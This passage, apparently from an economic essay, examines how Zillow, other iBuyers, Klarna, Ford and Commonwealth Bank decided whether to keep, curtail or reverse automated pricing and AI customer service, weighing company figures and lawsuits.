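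According to the complaint, holding an unsold house cost roughly $208 a day. At that rate, a month's delay would cost about $6,200, or 1.6% of Zillow's average home sale price that quarter. A delay of a month or two could have wiped out a normal profit, but it could not have caused most of a swing of 10 points or more. Delay did more harm when combined with the high purchase prices, because houses Zillow had overpaid for stayed on its books while the market cooled.

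Barton's other reason is the one that explains why Zillow closed the business instead of simply dropping the overlays. He said that growth would make earnings and the balance sheet too volatile. Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. If it paid $400,000 for each and held each for four months, it would own 20,000 homes worth $8 billion. At the end of September 2021 it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. If house prices came in 5% below forecast, it would lose $400 million, about three times what its core segment earned in a quarter.

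A wrong forecast for the whole market affects every house at once, and better valuations of individual houses would not remove this risk. They would reduce only the errors on single houses, which already partly cancel out across thousands of purchases because some offers are too high and others too low. Human buyers would face the same market risk if they bought as many houses with as much of Zillow's money, so it was a reason to stop trading houses whether people or algorithms set the prices.

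Competition probably contributed to the overlays. Barton had described iBuying as a race in which the winner might "take most" of the market, and according to the shareholders, managers overpaid to catch up with Opendoor. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make firms hand more decisions to software, but at Zillow it seems to have led managers to overrule the software when its cautious pricing limited growth. They did not slow purchases to let people examine each house more carefully, which would have restored human control but reduced growth.

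The two sides in the lawsuit had opposite reasons to slant their accounts. Shareholders could claim damages if managers had secretly overridden the algorithm, but not simply because house prices are hard to predict. Managers looked better if prices were unpredictable than if they had knowingly paid too much. The available evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which the software bid too low, managers overcorrected, and the company lacked the contractors to handle the houses it then bought. Zillow had so much at stake that these mistakes gave it a reason to leave the business.

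### What Zillow gave up and what it kept

Closing Zillow Offers ended both the software's role in pricing homes and the analysts' role in adjusting offers. Under the stopping rule, the losses were enough to justify closing, whether or not human buyers would have done better.

Zillow kept publishing the Zestimate, its estimate of a home's value, after it closed its home-buying business. A company can sensibly trust software for one purpose and not for another. If Zillow's software values a $400,000 house 5% too high, Zillow loses nothing directly by publishing the estimate, but it overpays by $20,000 if it buys the house at that price.

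Closing the home-buying business did not end algorithmic offers on Zillow's website. In 2022 Zillow agreed to let owners request offers through its site from Opendoor, a rival whose software could price the house and which would bear the risk. Zillow has also kept adopting AI where it does not have to stake money on a forecast. In October 2025 it launched an app that lets people search its listings inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The company has grown since it stopped buying homes. Its other segments had revenue of about $550 million in the third quarter of 2021, and four years later GeekWire reported quarterly revenue of $676 million.

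Zillow's managers chose to close the business; no court or regulator ordered them to. Barton and his co-founder Lloyd Frink held all of a class of shares with ten votes each, which would have made it harder for outside shareholders to force them out. But the managers were still under pressure. The share price had fallen by about 9% on the day Zillow confirmed the pause, and it fell by roughly another quarter the day after the company announced the closure.

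The closest comparison between Zillow's system and its staff comes from the analyst who saw $75,000 added to his price. He said that managers asked him to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and that each time he concluded the house would have sold at his own valuation but the add-on had made it too expensive. This is weak evidence for human pricing because he was judging his own valuations with hindsight, he reviewed only houses that had failed to sell, and Zillow was assessing him on his accuracy. His pricing process also began with the Zestimate. At most, his reviews suggest that an analyst and an algorithm together did better without the add-on than with it.

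## Home-buying firms compared: those that left and those that stayed

We can't tell from Zillow's exit alone whether it lost business by giving up the algorithm, because we don't know how it would have done if it had continued, but we can compare it with its rivals. Four well-known American companies were buying homes with the help of pricing software in 2021. Zillow left the business that November, and Redfin, a property website that also employs estate agents, left a year later. Opendoor and Offerpad stayed. If the software had outcompeted the ordinary way of selling a house, the firms that stayed should have prospered, partly at the expense of those that left.

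### How iBuyers made money

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses deeds and listings from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, between 2013 and 2018. The data include about 6,000 purchases by iBuyers. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of home sales rose from roughly 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018.

iBuyers typically resold a house after about 100 days for 5% more than they had paid. Most of this spread came from buying cheaply. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar houses in the same area and quarter, a discount of about $9,000, and they resold for 1.6% more than other sellers got. Owners accepted the discount because a house on the open market took 91 days to sell on average. The spread leaves out the fees that iBuyers charged, but also their wages, borrowing costs, repairs and property taxes, so it doesn't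 show that any of them made a profit.

The software could make an offer quickly because it used only part of the information about a house. Recorded features such as size, age and location explained over 80% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid, but only 68% of the variation in prices in sales that didn't involve them. Other buyers were probably also responding to things that aren't in the records, such as a good view or a neglected house next door. Some of the gap may be because iBuyers preferred newer and more uniform houses. Within the markets they entered, they bought nothing in the quarter of the housing stock that was hardest to price.

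### How a price that is right on average loses money

In an interview with Kiger (2021) in *Flip Flop*, Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, explains adverse selection by comparing good houses to peaches and bad ones to lemons. If an iBuyer offers the average price of the two, the owner of a peach feels underpaid and the owner of a lemon is delighted.

Suppose 100 houses look identical to the software. Eighty are sound and worth $400,000 each, while 20 have bad foundations and are worth $350,000 each. The software values every house at the average, $390,000. The iBuyer offers $380,000, expecting to make $10,000 on each.

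All 20 owners of defective houses accept, since they gain $30,000 each. Owners of sound houses would lose $20,000 each, so only those in a hurry, say another 20, accept. The iBuyer paid $380,000 each for 40 houses that are worth $375,000 on average. It loses $5,000 a house before any running costs, even though its valuations were correct on average.

The iBuyer may still lose money if it lowers its offer. At $370,000, the owners of defective houses still accept, but perhaps only ten owners of sound houses do, so the average house is worth about $366,700. Better information helps. If an inspection had screened out half of the defective houses at the original offer, the remaining 30 would have been worth about $383,300 on average, and the iBuyer would have made a small profit.

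The software's average error in this example is $16,000, or about 4% of the average value. Tomasz Piskorski, another co-author, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that an error of just above 5% of a home's value can make iBuyers' market share collapse. That figure comes from a later version of the study, due to appear in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Why slower, more careful buyers do worse

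The collapse occurs in a model that Buchak and colleagues built to find out what limits iBuyers. Homeowners in the model sometimes need to move, and some are more impatient than others. They can own only one house at a time, so they must sell before they buy. They can list the house and wait for a buyer, or sell to an iBuyer that completes the purchase in 15 days. The owner knows whether the house needs hidden repairs, while the iBuyer has only an imperfect signal. The iBuyer's houses also stand empty, so a leaking roof may go unnoticed.

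The researchers chose values that made the model match data from 2018, when iBuyers had 4.9% of sales, and then changed the iBuyer's abilities.

| Change to the iBuyer in the model | Its share of home sales |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Cannot tell good houses from bad | just above 1% |
| Takes 25 days to buy, with equally accurate prices | below 1% |
| Takes 90 days to buy | about 0% |
| Rents out its houses while selling them | about 14% |
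| Has perfect technology | at most 20% |

An extra ten days did slightly more damage than losing the ability to spot bad houses. This matters for revocation because careful human valuation takes time. A firm that replaced its software with people who examined each house at length would lose most of the customers who came for a quick sale. In the stopping rule, *h* is then roughly what the firm earns without buying houses. That would explain why neither Zillow nor Redfin kept buying homes with people setting the prices.

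The exact shares are less reliable than the general pattern. In the data, sellers the researchers classed as impatient asked 3.5% less than the others, but in the model they asked only 0.14% less. The value of speed depends on how impatient sellers are, so this mismatch weakens the most striking result. The data also come from years when most house prices were stable or rising.

Buchak and colleagues also apply the model to Zillow's failure. In June 2021, the typical house found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Sellers gain little from an iBuyer's speed in such a market, and those who still want to sell to it are mostly owners whose houses it has overvalued. In the model, the iBuyer's market share falls almost to zero. Buchak and colleagues argue that Zillow should therefore have bought fewer homes in 2021, as other iBuyers seem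 to have done late that year.

This explanation appears in a July 2022 revision, written after Zillow had left. It also fits poorly with the unusually high profits on the homes Zillow sold in early 2021, although rising prices may have hidden the bad purchases for a while. Adverse selection could also have combined with the increases that managers allegedly added to Zillow's offers, because an offer that is too high attracts owners of overvalued houses first.

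### Redfin leaves

Redfin announced in November 2022 that it would close its home-buying unit, RedfinNow, and cut about 13% of its staff, or some 860 people. Its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, told employees that buying homes took a lot of money and risk for a benefit that had become uncertain. Mortgage rates had more than doubled in a year, which forced RedfinNow to make lower offers, and Redfin expected the unit to lose money that year. The job cuts went well beyond RedfinNow because the company also expected fewer home sales in 2023, so they are a poor measure of the effect of giving up the algorithm.

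Kelman's reasons had more to do with capital and the housing market than with the quality of the software. Like Zillow, Redfin had a website and other services, so it could stop buying homes without closing the company.

### Opendoor shrinks and expands again

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, had little other business to rely on. It signed contracts to buy more than 6,000 homes in the second quarter of 2022, but rising mortgage rates then hurt its business. According to Real Estate News' *Opendoor CEO Kaz Nejatian* (2025), Opendoor bought 3,504 homes in the third quarter of 2024 and only 1,169 a year later. Meenan (2025), in *Opendoor Floats Plan to ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the company nearly lost its Nasdaq listing in 2025.

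In the same year, Opendoor agreed to pay $39 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who alleged that it had overstated how well its pricing algorithm could adjust to changing market conditions. Opendoor thus faced the same kind of claim as Zillow, even though it had stayed in the business.

Kaz Nejatian, who became Opendoor's chief executive in September 2025, said in the company's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) that it was "refounding Opendoor as a software and AI company". The Real Deal's *Opendoor dismisses third quarter loss, looks ahead to new era* (2025) reported that he promised profitability by 2027 and that the interim finance chief, Christy Schwartz, dismissed the latest losses as "the results of the old Opendoor". The plan was to buy more homes and sell them faster. Inman's *New Opendoor CEO's plan* (2025) gave a target of 35% more purchases in the next quarter, and purchases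 rose 46%.

The table shows what followed, with figures up to June 2026 from Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) and figures for the latest quarter from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Opendoor's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Value of homes held at the end | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | $1.05 billion | $90 million |
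| Fourth, 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | $0.93 billion | $1,096 million |
| First, 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | $1.14 billion | $173 million |
| Second, 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | $1.85 billion | $162 million |
| Third, 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | $2.57 billion | $218 million |

Opendoor's latest figures are consistent with its earlier ones. It held 5,459 homes at the end of June, and adding its purchases since then and subtracting its sales gives about 7,600 at the end of September. At a total of $2.57 billion, those homes average roughly $338,000 each, the same as in June.

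Opendoor's net losses overstate how badly its home trading went. Most of the loss in the fourth quarter of 2025 came from a $933 million charge for retiring debt early. The $218 million loss in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $69 million without $96 million of share-based pay and a $53 million write-down of unsold homes. In the second quarter, Opendoor had about $22,000 left from each home it sold after the direct costs of holding and selling it, but that did not cover overheads, share-based pay and interest. Zillow had the same problem in early 2021.

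In August 2026 Opendoor said it could reach its profit target without any recovery in the housing market. Three months later, according to 24/7 Wall St., management admitted it was behind on that target and blamed a slower housing market. The share of its listed homes on the market for more than 120 days had doubled in a quarter, from 9% to 18%. That was still much better than the 51% of a year earlier, so Nejatian's first year had not simply repeated the old company's mistakes. But Opendoor was buying nearly two homes for each one it sold, which made it heavily dependent on finding more buyers, and its inventory was approaching the 9,800 homes that Zillow held just before closing its home-buying business.

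### What AI does in Opendoor's pricing

Opendoor's announcements are vague about whether AI sets its prices, although its description of itself as an AI company suggests that it does. Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) credits "more accurate pricing" for part of the improvement in its results. In its announcement for the second quarter of 2026, the company lists "automated pricing and valuation technology" among the things it must manage and refine, and separately mentions using AI for "operational efficiency". We can't tell from these statements how often a person changes an offer, or whether a newer model has replaced the older statistical software.

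Opendoor's clearest efficiency gains are in running costs, which fell to about $3,000 for each home bought in the second quarter of 2026, from $8,400 a year earlier. Some of that fall would have happened without AI, because the company was spreading its costs over two and a half times as many homes.

Opendoor has also made less depend on its software's prices by handing some of the risk back to sellers, without taking any decisions away from the software. Under Cash Now, More Later, it pays the owner part of the money at once and more after the house is resold. Opendoor says that this puts much less of its capital at risk. It should also reduce adverse selection, because an owner who knows the house has bad foundations can expect a smaller second payment.

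### Offerpad cuts back

Offerpad reduced its home purchases after mortgage rates rose quickly late in the third quarter of 2026 and slowed home sales. Its revenue for the quarter was $78.1 million, below its forecast of $90 million to $100 million, and it completed 324 property transactions, according to *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026). Opendoor, by contrast, bought 11% more homes that quarter than in the one before.

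Offerpad cut back its buying but, like Zillow during its pauses, did not exit. Its cutback shows that a firm can limit its losses by buying fewer homes while still using the software. Zillow could have tried this in 2021, but a much smaller home-buying business would have had even more trouble covering its overheads.

### Did leaving cost Zillow or Redfin any business?

The companies that left gave up their revenue from selling houses, but rivals did not keep most of it for long. In the third quarter of 2026, even after quadrupling its purchases in a year, Opendoor bought only about half as many homes as Zillow had in the same quarter of 2021. Zillow had dropped out of the race Barton described, but by 2025 the market was too small for the winner to gain much.

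Zillow's other businesses don't seem to have suffered either. Their quarterly revenue grew by about 23% between 2021 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so the real growth was small, but annual sales of existing homes in the US also fell by roughly a third. A company that earns its money from estate agents and advertising did well to grow at all in that market. Zillow might have grown faster if owners had still come to it for instant offers, though its later referral deal with Opendoor let it keep providing them.

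Redfin's results are harder to interpret. According to Piskorski's article for Columbia Business School, its net profit margin was nearly −30% in 2022, then partly recovered but stayed negative. Rocket Companies, a large mortgage lender, bought Redfin in 2025. Redfin had hoped that RedfinNow's instant offers would bring customers to its agents, so closing RedfinNow may have lost it some customers. But its agents would have had far fewer sales to compete for after 2022 even with RedfinNow, and its results don't separate the two effects.

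The firms that stayed have not clearly benefited from doing so. By June 2026 Opendoor had an accumulated deficit of nearly $5.4 billion, roughly its total losses since its founding. In early November its market value was about $1.7 billion. Opendoor may still become profitable, and these losses may then look like an investment. Piskorski points out that Amazon also took a long time to make steady profits.

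Leaving has so far done Zillow little detectable harm. But we can't learn much from this about the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which comes from software that beats the human alternative. iBuyers' software was competing with estate agents and ordinary listings, which kept about 95% of sales even in the markets that Buchak and colleagues studied. Zillow's rivals were also failing to make money with their systems, so Zillow could safely drop its own.

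Zillow might have survived even if algorithmic home-buying had succeeded. In the model, an iBuyer with perfect technology handles at most a fifth of home sales, and real iBuyers resold their houses through ordinary listings, so most of the estate agents who pay Zillow would still have had work. A company that mainly bought houses would not have had that protection.

### Why four firms can't settle it

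Interest rates are the main reason to be cautious about this comparison. Thirty-year mortgage rates rose from about 3% in 2021 to about 7% by late 2022. Higher rates reduce the number of people who can buy a house, so an iBuyer holds each house for longer and pays more to finance it. Zillow left just before the worst of this. If rates had stayed at 3%, Opendoor might have made money and Zillow's exit might look like a costly mistake, even with software of exactly the same quality.

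The companies also differed before any of them decided whether to leave. Zillow and Redfin, which left, each had another large business, while Opendoor and Offerpad, which stayed, existed mainly to buy and sell homes. We therefore can't separate the effect of leaving on Zillow's later fortunes from the effect of owning one of the country's most popular property websites.

The same difference makes it hard to infer anything from Opendoor's decision to stay. Zillow's *h* was the profit of a healthy advertising business without the losses from buying homes, while Opendoor's was whatever it could earn after giving up almost everything it did, which may have been close to nothing. Opendoor's managers could have thought less of their software than Barton thought of Zillow's and still have had good reason to keep using it.

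## Klarna's customer service, 2024 to 2026

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and some of them will always need help with a refund, a return or a missed payment. If Klarna took this work away from its software, people would have to do it, whereas Zillow could stop buying houses. Klarna is therefore a better test of whether firms hand decisions back to people, provided that it did hand some back.

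### What the chatbot did

Klarna announced on 27 February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had been live for a month, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as they were with human agents. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. OpenAI lists the same results on its website.

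The figure of 700 is a full-time equivalent, the number of full-time employees who would produce the same output as the software. It depends on how long a person would have taken for each conversation. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents have about three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, they would have needed more than 2,600 agents. Klarna may have assumed that agents handle several chats at once, or that many of the chatbot's conversations took very little work.

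Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, tested the chatbot and found that it recited Klarna's help pages accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. Ivanova reports that he called it a filter in front of customer support. If Klarna includes such chats in the two-thirds it credits to the assistant, that figure overstates how many enquiries the assistant resolved alone.

The assistant's share of the work was also much smaller than its share of the chats. Klarna still had "a few thousand" outsourced human agents in May 2025. If that means 2,000 full-time people, the assistant did about 26% of the combined work, and if it means 3,000, about 19%. These figures are rough because some outsourced agents may work part-time or do other tasks, but they are consistent with software handling the many quick questions and people handling the slow ones.

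Klarna's plans went well beyond customer service. It stopped hiring for more than a year, and in August 2024 Siemiatkowski said the company was aiming for about 2,000 employees, with no deadline (Fortune, 2024).

### The pilot and what became of it

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna's pilot had only two agents at the time. They could work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours, which he compared to driving for Uber. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and its own enthusiastic customers.

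A spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that the recruits would also give feedback on Klarna's products. She said the assistant was still handling two-thirds of all customer enquiries. The two-thirds figure in the 2024 announcement covered only chats. If the later figure also covers phone calls and emails, the assistant's role had grown, though the spokesperson may have been speaking loosely.

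Two people could not have noticeably reduced the workload of software that did the work of 700. Even complete success would only have replaced outsourced agents with other people.

The pilot was still going in February 2026. According to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026), Siemiatkowski told a podcast that Klarna was asking its "most passionate" customers to work part-time from home. He said satisfaction scores were "through the roof". Mitchell does not say how many agents took part. The high scores are also hard to interpret, since these keen recruits may have dealt with different customers and problems from those the chatbot or the outsourced agents faced.

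### What Klarna kept automating

Klarna gave the assistant more work in the same year it began recruiting people. CX Dive (2025) reported that by November 2025 Siemiatkowski put the assistant's output at 853 full-time equivalents, up 22% since January, and its savings at $60 million. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) put the output at 800 in February 2026, which may be an older or rounded number.

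Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its filing to sell shares, and to about 2,907 by November 2025. Klarna did this by not replacing people who left, and average pay rose by about 60% over the three years, according to *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* (Shibu, 2025). In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported a 49% fall since late 2022, which implies that roughly 2,800 employees remained.

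However, the decline was slower than Siemiatkowski had predicted. In May 2025 he expected about 2,500 employees within a year. In February 2026 he expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, with about 20% leaving each year and no layoffs. If Klarna started with 2,800 employees, lost 20% each year and replaced none of them, its headcount would fall below 2,000 by the end of 2027. Taken literally, his later forecast therefore allows for considerable hiring. This is better evidence of a change of pace than the two agents are, although it concerns the whole company rather than customer service.

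Klarna's headcount is a poor measure of changes in its customer service workforce, because the outsourced agents work for other companies. Siemiatkowski has said that nobody at Klarna lost their job to the assistant and that the company bought less outsourced work. CX Dive wrote that Klarna laid off service staff who knew the business well. Both accounts could be partly right if the people who lost their work were employed by contractors.

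Klarna's accounts provide another check because they include its spending on customer service and operations. In the table, the third-quarter costs come from CX Dive, the customer numbers for those quarters from Shibu, and the second-quarter figures from Klarna (2026).

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Active customers | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | $42 million | 87 million | 48 cents |
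| Second, 2025 | $51 million | 111 million | 46 cents |
| Third, 2025 | $50 million | 114 million | 44 cents |
| Second, 2026 | $58 million | 120 million | 48 cents |

Spending rose while the assistant was supposedly saving $60 million. Both can be true, because the saving is measured against an estimate of what Klarna would have spent without the assistant. If the $60 million was a yearly saving, Klarna would have spent about $65 million in the third quarter of 2025 instead of $50 million, which is the only one of these figures that outsiders can check.

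The rise in cost per customer between mid-2025 and mid-2026 could reflect more human service, but it could equally come from higher pay, exchange rates or the "operations" part of the total. If the cost had stayed at 46 cents, Klarna would have spent only about $3 million less in the second quarter of 2026. At the pilot's starting pay, $3 million a quarter would cover roughly 150 more full-time agents, which would be a real expansion of the pilot but well short of the 853 agents' worth of work that Klarna attributed to the assistant.

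### Adding people without reducing automation

A company can hire more service agents while its software does more of the work, because the number of enquiries left for people depends on both how many arrive and what share the software handles. Suppose a company receives 3 million enquiries a month and its software handles two-thirds of them. The table shows what could happen next.

| What changes | Enquiries a month | Automated share | Handled by software | Handled by people |
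|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 million | 67% | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Customers increase | 3.6 million | 67% | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Customers increase and the software improves | 3.6 million | 70% | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |
| The company moves enquiries to people | 3.0 million | 50% | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| It does so while losing customers | 1.8 million | 50% | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
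| Simple questions stop arriving | 2.0 million | 50% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

When customers increase, the company needs 20% more human capacity even though it has taken no work back from the software. If the software also improves, people still have slightly more to do. A reporter who saw only the job advertisements would describe both cases as a return to human service. The reporter could make the opposite mistake if the company moves enquiries from software to people while losing customers, because it then needs fewer agents and may lay some off.

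A fall in the automated share doesn't prove a reversal either. In the last row, the company has redesigned its app so that a million customers no longer need to ask when their payment is due. The software used to answer those questions, so its share drops to half, but people still handle the same questions as before.

Staffing also depends on how long each enquiry takes. Once software answers the easy questions, agents are left with disputes and mistakes, which can take longer to resolve, so the company may need more agents for the same number of enquiries.

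Claiming that a company has reversed its automation requires evidence that people now handle some kinds of enquiry that the software used to handle. Hiring, headcount, total cost and the software's output in full-time equivalents can't establish this.

That last measure falls short because Klarna's customer base was also growing. The assistant's output rose 22% in roughly the first ten months of 2025, while active customers rose 31% in the year to September. If enquiries had grown as fast as customers, the automated share would have fallen from 67% to about 62%, and human agents would have handled about 50% more enquiries. Enquiries probably grew more slowly than customers, since spending on service and operations rose by only 19% in that year. Still, Klarna's critics could fairly point out that the assistant's share can fall even as its output rises.

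Showing that Klarna took decisions back would require a breakdown by type of enquiry, such as the percentage of refund disputes that the assistant settled without a person in 2024 and in 2026. The public figures for the assistant are only totals and averages, so the claim lacks the evidence it needs, and the steady two-thirds share counts somewhat against it.

### A company preparing to sell its shares

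Nearly all of these numbers come from Klarna, which had reasons to present itself as a leader in AI. Investors had cut its valuation from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022. Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing when it announced the assistant's results in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Wayt, in *Klarna’s AI Savings*, later described the company's talk of job cuts and savings as part of a "broader AI rebrand" ahead of a potential listing, although he thought its accounts gave some evidence of real savings.

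Klarna listed in New York on 10 September 2025 at $40 a share. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the company sold 5 million new shares in the offering, while existing shareholders sold more than 29 million. A higher price therefore mainly benefited existing shareholders. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that the timing made her wonder how much Klarna had managed its savings figures for appearance's sake.

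This motive explains Klarna's boasts in 2024 better than its admission in 2025. Klarna still wanted to sell shares when Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that quality had suffered, having paused its listing only a month earlier. He may have judged that customers and retailers needed reassurance more than investors needed another story about AI. Promising a human to anyone who asked also cost Klarna little, because thousands of outsourced agents were already answering customers.

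Klarna's spending figures deserve the most trust because it has to account for them under securities law. Companies may also have to pay shareholders who say they were misled, as Zillow and Opendoor both agreed to do over their pricing software. Klarna has far more freedom in how it counts full-time equivalents, because the term has no standard definition. Remarks on podcasts deserve the least weight, especially those about how delighted customers are.

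### Retreat, correction or premium service

Many journalists treated the pilot as a retreat from AI, and some still do. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Klarna among companies whose systems failed to deliver the expected results. Siemiatkowski's own words are the best evidence for this view. Leggett also said customers had complained about generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions, and she called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment".

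But Siemiatkowski may not have been criticising the chatbot. He said that cost had been too important "when organising this", and his next sentence was about the quality of human support. He was explaining a plan to replace outsourced agents, and Klarna had used outsourcing as well as AI to save money, so he may have meant that cheap contractors gave poor service. That would fit Klarna's statements, before and after the interview, that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. But if the human service had deteriorated, the assistant would only have matched a lower standard.

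Klarna's next steps also do not suggest a retreat from AI. It gave the assistant more work in 2025 and continued to shrink its workforce. On 17 November 2026 it opened a new AI assistant, meant to help with shopping, bookings and returns, to a small group of users (EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026)). The original assistant already handled returns in 2024, so Klarna is still assigning them to software after nearly three years of experience.

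The evidence fits a correction at the margin better. On this view, Klarna found that the cheapest way to handle difficult enquiries was not the most profitable, so it spent more on the people who handle them and left the simple ones to software. A firm that applied the stopping rule separately to each type of enquiry would do the same. Leggett expects this division too, with simple questions going entirely to AI.

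Even this may overstate how much the automation changed, since most of the correction seems to have been about which people do the human share of the work. Klarna wanted agents who already knew its products, so it looked to its own customers. Recruiting them was a clever way to replace expertise it may have lost when it cut back on human agents. Keeping human agents also held down the cost of a larger reversal, because a company that still employs or contracts thousands of them can send them more enquiries right away, whereas one that has automated everything must first find and train them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that firms will let such human alternatives decline, but Klarna had not done so by early 2026.

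The remaining interpretation is that Klarna began to treat human contact as a premium product. At a London event in June 2025, Siemiatkowski said human service was "always going to be a VIP thing" and compared it to hand-stitched clothing, which people pay more for than mass-produced clothing. ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* took this to mean customers might have to pay to reach a person. In February 2026 he again spoke of VIP service, but said everyone who wanted a human connection should get one. Klarna would find it hard to sell human service as a luxury if everyone could have it, unless paying customers got faster or better agents.

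Klarna now has a paid product through which it could sell access to human agents. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 122 million active customers, and its paid subscribers had tripled in a year, bringing in $43 million, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). It had spent $58 million on all customer service and operations in the previous quarter. Yet Klarna described the membership plans it launched in August as offering what customers value most, "cashback and benefits", and didn't mention human agents. The premium interpretation therefore describes how Siemiatkowski talks about the future better than it describes anything Klarna is known to charge for. If Klarna did start charging for human service, it could employ more people without giving up profit or losing confidence in its software.

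## Other firms that brought people back

Klarna never published enough to show which enquiries, if any, it moved from software to people. Ford, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, McDonald's and YouTube have each revealed more about what went wrong with their automation and what people did afterwards.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its automated quality tools fell short. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters, "We had been relying more and more on automated quality systems," according to *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, a Bloomberg story carried by TTNews. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly expected that feeding its design requirements to an AI would produce good cars. It had paid too little attention to engineers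 who had seen many models through from design to production. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, Ford had codified its written requirements but not the knowledge in those engineers' heads.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each veteran engineer costs $200,000 a year to employ, which is only a guess, all 350 cost $70 million a year. Preventing about 1.5% of the recall bill would cover that, so a firm that cared only about profit would also have hired them.

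The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for failure-prone parts before designs reach the factory. They have also reprogrammed the AI tools, which Ford still uses. On the assembly line, Ford relies heavily on AI, including a vision system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hoses and electrical connections at 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. When it finds a problem, it alerts an operator, who corrects the fault, so the system assists people more than it decides for them.

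Ford partly credits AI for its recovery. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI "has been an important part of our quality gains", alongside the expertise of Ford's staff (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). In 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier.

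It is hard to say how much of that rise the veterans caused, because Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply chain and manufacturing divisions, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and overhauled its software testing (Ford, 2026). Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, which it attributes to better software, and engineers hunting for faulty parts probably had little to do with that. Ford also remains the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because they mostly involve cars Ford has already sold, but it also means that future recalls will be the best test of the veterans' work.

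### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of hiding its call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

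The bank reversed its decision on 21 August, four days before the next hearing. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. The rising number of calls had therefore weakened the bank's legal position as well as its business case. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

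Both sides may have been right about the calls. The bot could have answered 2,000 calls a week while the total grew by more than that, leaving staff busier. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would last for several months.

Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cut. Shared among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day each. If a call takes ten minutes, that is an hour and a half of work per person, so the bot was saving the work of about nine full-time people, or 18 if agents spend only half their paid time on calls. The 45 may have had other duties, or the bank may have expected the bot to take on more, but the published numbers still gave reason to doubt the decision.

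The bank reversed the redundancies but did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot, so this may not be an exit. The reversal covered only half of the 90 job cuts that Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) linked to the new system. Separately, the bank had been testing an AI chatbot called Hey CommBank since late 2024.

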